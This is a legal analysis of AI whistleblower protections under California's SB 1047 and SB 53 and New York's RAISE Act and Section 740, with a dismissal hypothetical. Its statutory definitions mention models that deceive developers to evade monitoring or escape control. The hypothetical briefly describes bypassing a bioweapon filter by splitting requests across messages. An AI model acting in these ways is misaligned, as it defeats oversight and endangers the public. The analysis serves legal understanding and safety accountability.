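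The report cannot have been the origin of SB 53's protections, because the bill's March text already covered dangers that broke no law, as the final SB 1047 had. SB 53's use of a good-faith standard for the internal channel and "reasonable cause to believe" for reports to the government dates back to SB 1047's April 2024 text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection nevertheless writes that the employee section takes the group's recommendations into account. That is fair for the range of reports the section protects, though the bill already protected that range when the group endorsed it.

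The report had a clearer effect on the rest of the bill. By 12 July, business groups were objecting to a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, so Wiener must have added that duty after the April hearing. The bill also came to require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. These changes made the employee section one part of a transparency bill, and employees could eventually report violations of the new duties too.

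### The cuts of September 2025

The employee section changed most between 2 and 5 September, days before the legislature finished its work. For a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly committee listed thirteen ways the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". One change removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which the committee said would leave outside red-teamers and auditors with no protection under the section.

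The new text also narrowed protection for the companies' own staff, covering only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The evaluator in the earlier example would still qualify because assessing such risks is her job, but an engineer who worked beside her and saw the same test results might not. This limit probably excludes more people with useful information than the removal of contractors does, but the committee did not list it as a separate change.

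| | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, March 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it protects | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | The same groups | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What a person reporting danger to the government must believe, with reasonable cause | A model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer's activities pose a critical risk | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
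| How large the harm must be | Mass casualties or, for most kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Who must run an anonymous channel | Every covered developer | Every covered developer | Large frontier developers only |

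Throughout, employees needed reasonable cause to believe that a danger existed, but by September that danger had to be "specific and substantial" as well as catastrophic. The list of causes also narrowed. The March text counted any cyberattack, while the later text counts only one that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

Some changes helped employees. The threshold for deaths or injuries fell from 100 to 50, and the model now only had to contribute materially to them. Employees could also take reports to their own managers, and they could report any breach of the new transparency rules, whereas the March text had covered only misleading statements about critical risk.

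Under the final text, covered employees can report a danger that results from a foreseeable risk, even if that risk has not yet caused harm. They can also report a breach of the transparency rules that has hurt nobody. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the text protects employees only once someone has been hurt. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees are covered, not what they can report.

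### Who asked for the cuts

No public record identifies who asked for the removal of contractors. The best evidence comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored both bills. He told the Public Press that AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team to consider the publicity and economic harm that could follow if the law protected insiders who revealed proprietary information. He also defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against a company.

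His argument has some merit, because a contractor may work for several rival companies and carry secrets between them. But even the broad early drafts protected only reports made to the government or inside the company, which limited the damage a careless or malicious report could do. He also gave no example of a contractor misusing a similar law.

Just after the bill passed, the Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, and he said he could not recall the details. His office later said it could not name the people and organisations involved. His staff acknowledged that he had talked to TechNet, a technology trade group, before the vote, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Neither fact shows that TechNet or Anthropic requested a particular cut. The Senate Rules Committee released letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions,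 but it disclosed no direct communication with Wiener or his staff.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprints part of the fullest objection on record, a joint letter from CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The groups were still unsatisfied after the amendments of 5 September, when they wrote the letter. They argued that California should not rewrite its whistleblower law for a single industry. They also thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for a research field in which people disagree about what counts as a risk.

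Their second point raises a real difficulty, though legislatures have used similar phrases in other whistleblower laws for decades. Their claim that existing law is sufficient is weaker. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health or safety, but its whistleblower provision deals with fraud. They also cite a California law on unsafe working conditions, which would not cover reports about a model that endangers the public.

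Some of the bill's early supporters were unhappy for the opposite reason. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which represents technology industry whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, had backed an early draft partly for its broad protections, but told the Public Press that the final version was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another AI safety law.

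### Did the letter cause the provisions?

SB 1047 already included protection from retaliation, coverage of contractors and the anonymous channel before either the "right to warn" letter or Vox's reports appeared. SB 53's employee protections were therefore not simply the legislature's response to the letter.

The letter may well have encouraged legislators to widen the protections that summer, or made the change easier to defend. Its signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and within three months the legislature passed a bill that protected employees who reported dangers that were not illegal. The Assembly committee quoted the letter in the same analysis that recorded Wiener's promise to expand the protections. The ban on silencing employees through their terms of employment also looks like a response to OpenAI's contracts.

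But the committee quoted the letter to explain why the public needed oversight of AI companies in general, and did not connect it to that promise. Older statutes, such as those for federal employees and railway workers, already protected reports of danger, so lawmakers could also have found the idea there. When the same committee analyzed SB 53's employee section a year later, it relied on the working group and did not mention the letter. Neither Wiener's statement in that analysis nor Gandhi's remarks to the Public Press credits the letter.

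Older laws in other industries already protected reports of unsafe but lawful practices, as did the final text of Wiener's own SB 1047. In an interview after SB 53 passed, however, Wiener called that bill's protection for such reports "a very bold new step" and said it was the first he knew of.

The demands that responded most directly to OpenAI's exit agreements had less success than the general idea of protecting insiders. A ban on employment terms that silence workers appeared in SB 1047 after the dispute but was missing from SB 53 by March 2025. The signatories had also asked companies not to interfere with vested equity, since threats to do so had made the exit agreements effective. The Public Press notes that SB 53 does not mention such threats, and neither did the employee section of SB 1047.

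## What does SB 53 give an employee who reports a danger?

SB 53's employee protections took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts them in three new sections of the state's Labor Code. Section 1107 defines terms, Section 1107.1 sets out the rights and remedies, and Section 1107.2 contains a single sentence about share prices. A separate part of the law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets out what companies must publish and report, and employees can report a company that breaks it.

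### Which companies and employees the law covers

The protections apply only at frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

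LawAI listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. The true number was probably higher, because SB 53 does not require companies to publish how much computing power they use. An employee at another company might need to know about its training runs to tell whether the law protects her.

The right to report a danger belongs to covered employees, the staff "responsible" for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

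- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

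The law does not list the job titles it covers. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risks. The broad reading seems somewhat more likely to succeed because the legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally, but the word "responsible" must still exclude some employees.

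SB 53 does not cover contractors. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee. It also notes that the Labor Code governs only employment contracts under California law, so SB 53 may not protect staff in a company's foreign offices.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

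- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under Section 1107.2, a fall in share value is not property damage, so it does not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

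CEB's guide for lawyers, *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), may overstate what SB 53 covers. It says the law would protect an engineer who reports internally that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload transformers and cause more than $1 billion in damage. That is doubtful, because a system that gives bad instructions by mistake is not helping to build a weapon or committing one of the listed crimes, and it may still be fully under its operator's control. The size of the damage alone does not bring the report under the law. CEB's example of a security analyst who finds people using a model for automated attacks on critical infrastructure is also uncertain, because those people may be overseeing what the model does.

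To be protected, a covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" resulting from the catastrophic risk. This could exclude some purely financial disasters. A model that stole $2 billion on its own would meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, but a company could argue that the theft endangered nobody's health or safety.

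SB 53's Labor Code definitions refer to foundation models of any size, while its transparency rules refer mainly to frontier models, those above the computing threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving that model to the state.

### Reporting a danger and reporting a violation

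A covered employee can report a qualifying danger even if no law is broken. Without this protection, the evaluator in the earlier example had no claim in 2025. If her company is a frontier developer, Section 1107.1 now protects her report to the attorney general about a model that gives expert help with a pathogen, as long as the help goes beyond what is publicly available.

Employees not covered by Section 1107.1 can still use Section 1102.5 to report violations of law, including violations of SB 53, since it is a state statute. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves this right and extends it to violations of the whistleblower provisions themselves. For example, a software engineer with no safety duties could report that her company had retaliated against a colleague on the safety team.

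A covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53's transparency rules can use both Section 1107.1 and Section 1102.5. This can help her because Section 1102.5 offers some protections that Section 1107.1 lacks. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), it protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity and employees whose relatives have reported a violation. LawAI criticises SB 53 for leaving out family members, but this omission affects only reports of danger.

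| | Danger that breaks no law | Violation of law, including SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main section | 1107.1 | 1102.5 |
| Who can report | Covered employees | Any employee |
| Government recipients | The attorney general or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or any employee with that authority |
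| Punishment before a suspected report | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Trade secrets | No exception for the employer | The employer may act against an employee who breaches their confidentiality |

### What SB 53 makes illegal

The transparency rules greatly increase the number of safety problems that any employee can report. A frontier developer of any size breaks the law if it does one of the following:

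- releases a new or substantially modified frontier model without publishing a transparency report, which covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions
- fails to report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it
- fails to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
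- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk

Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. Misleading the public about whether they are following their framework is a separate violation.

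For an employee who is not covered, the duty to follow the framework is probably the most useful of these. It addresses the working group's example of a company that ignores its own safety policy. If a large frontier developer now skips a test that its framework requires before release, it breaks the law. Any employee can report this to the government under Section 1102.5 without showing that the model threatens anyone. The duty's usefulness depends on how much the company has promised in its framework.

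SB 53 exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an error in a published report is not automatically illegal. An employee who reports a false statement would have a stronger case if she knew that managers had seen contrary test results before they published it.

An employee may not know whether her company has reported an incident to the state, and she cannot request a copy of the report because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. LawAI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, since employees might otherwise go to the attorney general unnecessarily. CEB mistakenly tells lawyers that companies send incident reports to the attorney general, but SB 53 requires companies to send them to the Office of Emergency Services.

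That office must also accept incident reports from the public. But Section 1107.1 does not list it as a recipient, so a covered employee who warns it about a danger that breaks no law may lose her protection. Writing to the attorney general, who is a listed recipient, would be safer.

### Who may receive a report

Section 1107.1 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. An employee does not have to go to her employer first. The section does not protect reports to journalists or the public.

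Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that "Attorney General" in SB 53 could mean the state or the federal one. This ambiguity should rarely matter. SB 53 requires "the Attorney General" to report to the California legislature on what covered employees disclose, which plainly refers to the state official. The U.S. attorney general would also qualify as a federal authority anyway. The article also questions whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority", which is a more serious doubt. LawAI shares it, and SB 53 does not define the term.

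Covered employees may also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Under the hotline statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, officials must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential, but only during their initial review. LawAI overlooks this rule when it says that SB 53's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. Because the rule refers to calls, it may not protect someone who sends a letter. A call also cannot by itself start a legal deadline.

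Reports from covered employees are exempt from public records requests. The attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. These precautions suggest that the legislature expected employees to report confidential information. Section 1107.1 also lacks Section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets. On a plain reading, a company may not punish a covered employee for giving the attorney general a trade secret that reveals a qualifying danger. It is less clear whether the company could still sue her under federal trade secrets law, because that law's immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law.

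SB 53 does not require the attorney general to investigate a report or reply to it. From 1 January 2027, however, the attorney general must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. It may also omit an ordinary engineer's warning about a broken framework, because the requirement applies only to reports from covered employees.

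### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report under Section 1107.1. The ban covers contracts, which Section 1102.5 does not mention. It also covers enforcement, so a company cannot use a nondisclosure agreement signed before 2026 to stop such a report.

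Another clause forbids new contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by Section 1102.5. These include reports of violations of laws unrelated to AI, such as tax or employment laws. The clause applies only to covered employees and does not mention enforcing old contracts.

The ban leaves much of a typical silencing agreement intact. A company may ask an employee to promise not to criticise it in public, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements, so long as the promise does not prevent a protected report. SB 53 does not specify whether someone remains a covered employee after leaving. A court could reasonably treat an exit agreement as a contract with a covered employee if she signed it before her last day, but the text less clearly protects a warning she sends a year later. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and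 a federal body.

Frontier developers must give covered employees clear notice of their rights. They can keep a notice posted in every workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff. Alternatively, they can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure the employee acknowledges it. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, presents both methods as mandatory, but the statute requires only one.

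A company that chooses written notices has to decide which employees are covered. That decision could help an employee later, because a company that has sent her the notice every year will struggle to persuade a court that she was never covered.

Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel like the one in SB 1047. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that her information shows a qualifying danger or a violation of the transparency rules. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken, so the channel has to let the company send messages to someone it cannot identify. The company must also report quarterly to its officers and directors, but it need not report to any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

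Smaller frontier developers do not have to provide this channel. Some legal summaries omit this limit, including those by Greenberg Traurig and by Gray and Noveroske, which say that "employers" must set up the process. CEB and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) describe the limit correctly. An employee of a company with, say, $200 million in revenue who relied on a summary that omits it might wait for monthly updates that the company does not have to send.

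LawAI warns that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry may use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company finds out who she is and punishes her. She can use the channel if she acts in good faith, which means she honestly believes what she reports, but Section 1107.1 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief.

### What an employee can win

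Section 1107.1 helps an employee who sues by giving her a favourable burden of proof, quick access to court orders, and a chance to recover her legal costs.

The hardest part of a retaliation case is usually proving why the employer dismissed someone, since the employer holds most of the evidence. The enacted text keeps the March 2025 draft's shift in the burden of proof. The employee must first show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that her report was a contributing factor in the developer's action, though not necessarily the main one. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it had legitimate reasons independent of her report.

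The legislature copied this rule almost word for word from Section 1102.6, which governs claims under Section 1102.5. In 2022 the California Supreme Court confirmed that courts should use the rule in those cases, so judges applying SB 53 will have earlier cases to follow. Smith's (2026) guide to Section 1102.5 credits the 2022 decision and a series of amendments with making that section one of an employee's most powerful tools against retaliation.

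A covered employee can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that requires the company to do something or stop doing it, while her case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider the harm to her and whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. If she wins an injunction, the company cannot suspend it by appealing, but it can still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim. A court could presumably order the company to reinstate a dismissed employee during her case, which would be especially valuable if her shares are still vesting.

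If the employee wins her case, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. The section does not authorize fees for a company that wins.

Lawyers disagree about whether the employee can also recover damages. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says relief is limited to injunctions and attorney's fees, while Greenberg Traurig says employees may pursue damages for any harm they suffer. Section 1107.1 does not mention damages, but its remedies are in addition to those under all other California laws. The text best supports Mayer Brown's description, which is that an employee can sue for an injunction and also seek whatever existing law provides.

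The remedies under existing law depend on what the employee reported. If she reported a violation, she can seek damages and the $10,000 civil penalty under Section 1102.5, as Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) confirms.

If she reported only a lawful danger, her right to money is less certain. LawAI treats the $10,000 penalty as applying to SB 53's protections, but Section 1102.5 provides it only for violations of that section. She would have two reasonable arguments:

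- She could sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, and can now name Section 1107.1 as the statute that her dismissal offended.
- She could rely on Section 98.6 of the Labor Code, which also carries a penalty of up to $10,000. It refers to conduct protected by Chapter 5 of the code, and SB 53's protections are in Chapter 5.1. But it also bars retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them", and a court might include the right to report a danger.

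SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation does not apply to retaliation. Only the attorney general can seek it, and only from large frontier developers that break the transparency rules.

An employee may also be able to complain to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces the Labor Code, instead of going to court. Section 1107.1 refers to "administrative" proceedings, which suggests that the legislature expected such complaints. But in June 2026, the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, a list of the laws the commissioner enforces, included Section 1102.5 but not Section 1107.1. This may be an oversight. An employee who has reported a violation would be safer citing both sections, and normally has one year from the retaliation to complain.

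### A failed safeguard, from first worry to lawsuit

Suppose an employee of a large frontier developer tests the safeguards that should stop a released model from helping people make biological weapons. On 3 March she discovers that the main filter fails when a user splits a request across several innocent-looking messages. The model then gives expert-level help that she cannot find in textbooks or published papers. In its framework, the company says it will restrict any model whose safeguards fail in this way.

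She emails the test results to her manager the same day. Section 1107.1 protects this email because her manager has authority over her. She also submits the results through the anonymous channel. By mid-April nobody has answered her email, and the monthly update has not arrived. The missing update violates the whistleblower provisions, and she can report that violation under Section 1102.5.

On 4 May she writes to the attorney general, describing the danger and explaining that the company appears to be breaking its framework. The second point could be worth money to her because it brings Section 1102.5 into the case. She leaves out the company's secret training methods because neither point requires them. On 20 May the company dismisses her, saying her position is no longer needed.

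If she sues under Section 1107.1, she has to establish several things before the company has to justify the dismissal:

1. Her employer is a frontier developer. The company's training records should settle this, and she can ask for them in the lawsuit.
2. She was a covered employee. Testing safeguards against biological weapons fits the definition well, and any annual notice she acknowledged would help.
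3. She had reasonable cause to believe that the failed filter posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company had broken the transparency rules. Her test results and her comparison with published sources matter here, because help that is already available elsewhere does not count.
4. She reported to someone on the statutory list. Her manager and the attorney general both qualify.
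5. Her report contributed to the dismissal. Good performance reviews before March, a hostile message from her manager afterwards, or the company's decision to hire a replacement would all be useful evidence.

The company may not have known about her letter to the attorney general and may not have linked her to the anonymous report. Her email of 3 March has neither problem, because her manager knew she sent it. An employee who had used only the anonymous channel would first have to show that the company had worked out who she was.

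The timing may also help her. The company dismissed her 78 days after her first report. Under Section 98.6, if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of protected activity, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption clearly covers reports of violations under Section 1102.5, so her email would have been more useful if it had mentioned the broken framework as well as the danger. Her letter to the attorney general did mention both, and she sent it 16 days before the dismissal, within the 90 days.

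The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might well win if it can produce a plan from January to close her whole team, with her name on the list, and it dismissed everyone else on that list. It will probably lose if it closed only her position and has no record of considering this before March. Even if it had a good reason to cut costs, it must show that it would have acted on that reason without her report.

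The burden of proof shifts only on the reason for the dismissal, so a well-advised company would concentrate on the points the employee must still prove. It might argue that the model gave no more help than a textbook, or that she could not reasonably have believed that more than 50 people were at risk, and expert witnesses could disagree about both. If she also reports that the company violated its own framework, she has a simpler alternative, because a court can compare what the company promised with what it did.

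The employee can ask for an injunction as soon as she files her case. If she wins, she can seek attorney's fees, and her report of a violation gives her a clear basis for damages and a penalty of up to $10,000. None of these remedies would require the company to repair the filter; that would depend on what the attorney general did with her letter.

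## Why does New York's RAISE Act have no employee protections?

New York's RAISE Act contained employee protections when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, but they were removed before the legislature voted on it in June. The bill therefore had none when it reached Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it on 19 December 2025. The text that replaced it on 27 March 2026 has none either.

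### What the original bill offered

The first version was S6953, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It applied to "large developers", companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Under Section 1422, they could not stop an employee from giving information to the company or the state attorney general, or retaliate against an employee who did so or threatened to.

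The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with limited human intervention. Section 1422 applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", so she could report a danger even if the company had broken no law.

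The section counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Its definition of a contractor included a person working alone, which avoided a flaw in California's early drafts. A large developer's contractors had to obey the same rules, so a testing firm could not punish its own staff for reporting a client's model.

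Section 1422 offered limited remedies. An employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, but only the attorney general could sue for the civil penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which went to the employee. The section did not provide for damages or attorney's fees, or require an anonymous reporting channel. It did leave employees' rights under other laws intact.

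### Four texts with a Section 1422

The first amended version, New York State Senate bill S6953-A, still had the employee section and the $10,000 penalty. It also required companies to tell employees about their rights when they started work and within 90 days of the law taking effect, in addition to posting a notice.

The next version, S6953-B, removed the employee protections. In the New York State Senate's printed text of that version, Section 1422 is titled "Violations" and sets penalties for breaking the transparency rules. The same revision dropped the annual audits and stated that the law creates no private right of action, which means individuals cannot sue under it.

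Hochul clearly signed this version. The *2025 End of Session Report* lists the law as S6953B, Chapter 699 of 2025, and the replacement bill, A9449, names S6953-B as the source of the law it repeals.

A9449, published by the New York State Senate, uses the number 1422 for a section on incident reports. Its "Loss of equity" section only repeats SB 53's rule on falling share prices. It does not protect employees' shares, which were at issue in OpenAI's exit agreements.

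This history probably explains much of the confusion about the RAISE Act. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), published on 12 May, correctly described the employee section while it was still in the bill. But days after the June vote, O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025) said that the legislation required companies to "create protections for employees and whistleblowers", which was no longer true. Some law firms' summaries of the law signed in December make the same mistake. All four texts contain a Section 1422, but it deals with employees only in the first two.

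### Why did the sponsors remove it?

Neither Gounardes nor Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, appears to have explained the cut publicly. A sponsor's memo or the June floor debate may contain a reason. For now, any explanation has to rest on the timing and Bores's earlier statements.

In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores was still defending the employee section a little more than a month before the legislative session was due to end on 17 June. He conceded that a $10,000 penalty was nothing to companies of this size and said he would have liked a much higher one. But $10,000 was the standard penalty in many fields in New York, and an attempt the year before to raise it for child labour violations had failed.

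Bores also told the podcast that the bill would barely change whistleblower law, because New York already had "so much on the books". He described existing law as protecting reports of illegal behaviour, and said the bill was "just adding that bit about catastrophic risk". But since 2021, Section 740 of the Labor Law, New York's general whistleblower statute, has also protected reports of dangers that break no law. Someone may have pointed this out to the sponsors in the following weeks, which would have made the new section look largely unnecessary. This is a guess, but it fits Bores's reasoning better than the alternatives do.

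The sponsors may instead have wanted to leave enforcement to the attorney general. The employee's injunction was the only remedy in the original bill that a private person could seek in court, and the revision that deleted it also ruled out private lawsuits. However, the sponsors could have kept the ban on retaliation and dropped only the injunction.

Companies may also have asked for the protections to be cut. Bores said he had accepted probably 90% of the feedback he received from industry, but no public evidence connects a company or trade group to this change. It seems strange that companies would lobby against a $10,000 penalty, unless they were worried about their employees talking to the attorney general.

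Hochul probably didn't cause the removal, since the section was gone before the bill reached her, but she had a chance to restore it. Bores explained on the podcast that a New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature passes amendments she has negotiated with the sponsors early in the next session. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December Hochul crossed out the text of the RAISE Act and proposed language almost identical to SB 53's. The text that became law in March 2026 closely follows SB 53's transparency rules but leaves out its employee protections.

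Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* argued that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant because the big developers already had to follow it in California. This is a fair point about safety frameworks, which companies publish online for everyone, but a weaker one about employee protections, because California's Labor Code may not cover someone hired to work in New York. The legislature therefore copied the rules that already benefited New Yorkers and omitted the employee protections that New York workers probably could not get from California law.

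### What Section 740 already does

Before 2021, Section 740 was a poor substitute for an AI-specific law. An employee had to show an actual violation of the law that created a substantial and specific danger, according to Safety+Health's *New York expands whistleblower protections for private-sector employees*. A 2025 decision published by the New York State Unified Court System notes that courts routinely dismissed claims when the violation did not create a specific danger to public health. The legislature wanted to protect people who reported offences that do not endanger health, such as tax evasion.

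The 2021 amendment separated the two requirements, so an employee now has protection if she reasonably believes either that her employer is breaking a law or that its conduct "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", in the wording of Columbia University's notice to its staff. She can also refuse to take part in the conduct. The statute applies "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties", so an engineer with no safety role can use it.

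The amendment also widened the definition of an employee. Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees Expand in New York* explains that an employer could previously defeat a claim by showing that the worker was an independent contractor. The statute now covers contractors who are not themselves employers, and it also covers former employees. A freelance red-teamer whom SB 53 leaves out would probably qualify.

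The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), a bill that would revise the statute, includes its full text. Employees may report to a supervisor or a "public body", which includes courts, police, government agencies, and members of Congress or a state legislature. Retaliation covers more than dismissal, since an employer may not "penalize" an employee or "in any other manner discriminate" against her. That would plausibly cover a company that kept paying a researcher but shut her out of her work. An employer also may not threaten to report an employee or her family to the immigration authorities, or harm a former employee's prospects elsewhere.

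An employee has two years to sue, twice as long as before 2021, and either side can ask for a jury. A court can order the employer to do any of the following:

- stop the retaliation
- give the employee her old job or an equivalent one, or pay her for future earnings instead
- restore her benefits and seniority, and compensate her for lost wages and "other remuneration", which might include shares
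- pay her attorney's fees
- pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000
- pay punitive damages, if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton

Section 740 will also become more useful when the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large frontier developer that ignores its published framework will be violating a New York statute, and any of its employees in the state can report that under Section 740. The RAISE Act's bar on private lawsuits should not block Section 740 claims, because it applies only to suits under the RAISE Act. Even before 2027, an employee might argue that a breach of SB 53 counts as a violation under Section 740, which refers to any "federal, state or local statute" and does not expressly limit this to New York's laws.

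### The three laws compared

| | Deleted Section 1422 | Section 740 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | Large developers' employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Any employer's current and former employees, and independent contractors who are not employers | Frontier developers' employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
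| What danger counts | An unreasonable or substantial risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
| Violations of law | Not covered | Any law, rule or regulation | The transparency rules |
| Recipients outside the company | State attorney general | Any public body | Attorney general or a federal authority |
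| Must she tell her employer first? | No | Usually, before going to a public body | No |
| Silencing agreements | Probably barred if they prevent a report | Not mentioned | Barred if they prevent a report |
| What she can win | Temporary injunction; up to $10,000 if the attorney general sues | Job, lost pay, attorney's fees, up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages | Injunction and attorney's fees; damages depend on other laws |
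| Proof of the employer's reasons | No special rule | Employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds | Employer needs clear and convincing evidence once she shows that her report contributed |
| Anonymous internal channel | No | No | Large frontier developers only |

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier examples works in New York. She finds that a model gives expert help with a pathogen and emails her manager, who tells her a week later that the company will release the model anyway. She writes to the attorney general, and the company fires her. Section 740 suits her case well because she told her employer first, she does not have to show that the release was illegal or that 50 people were at risk, and she can sue for her job and lost pay. Under the deleted section alone, she could have asked for a temporary court order, and the attorney general could have chosen to sue for $10,000.

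Section 740 is therefore the best of the three for a New York evaluator. SB 53 would make it easier for her to prove why the company fired her, but she may not be able to use it. The original bill would have let her rely on both Section 740 and the deleted section, so the fairest comparison is between the two together and Section 740 alone. The deleted section would have improved her position in several ways.

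Section 740 normally requires an evaluator to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor and give the company a reasonable chance to fix a problem before she reports it to a public body such as the attorney general. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* describes two exceptions that would often help. She can skip this step if she reasonably believes that her supervisor would conceal the evidence, or already knows about the problem and will not correct it. A third exception covers imminent and serious dangers, but a company could argue that an unreleased model is not an imminent danger. If she misjudges these exceptions, she loses her protection for the outside report, so she would be wise to email her manager first.

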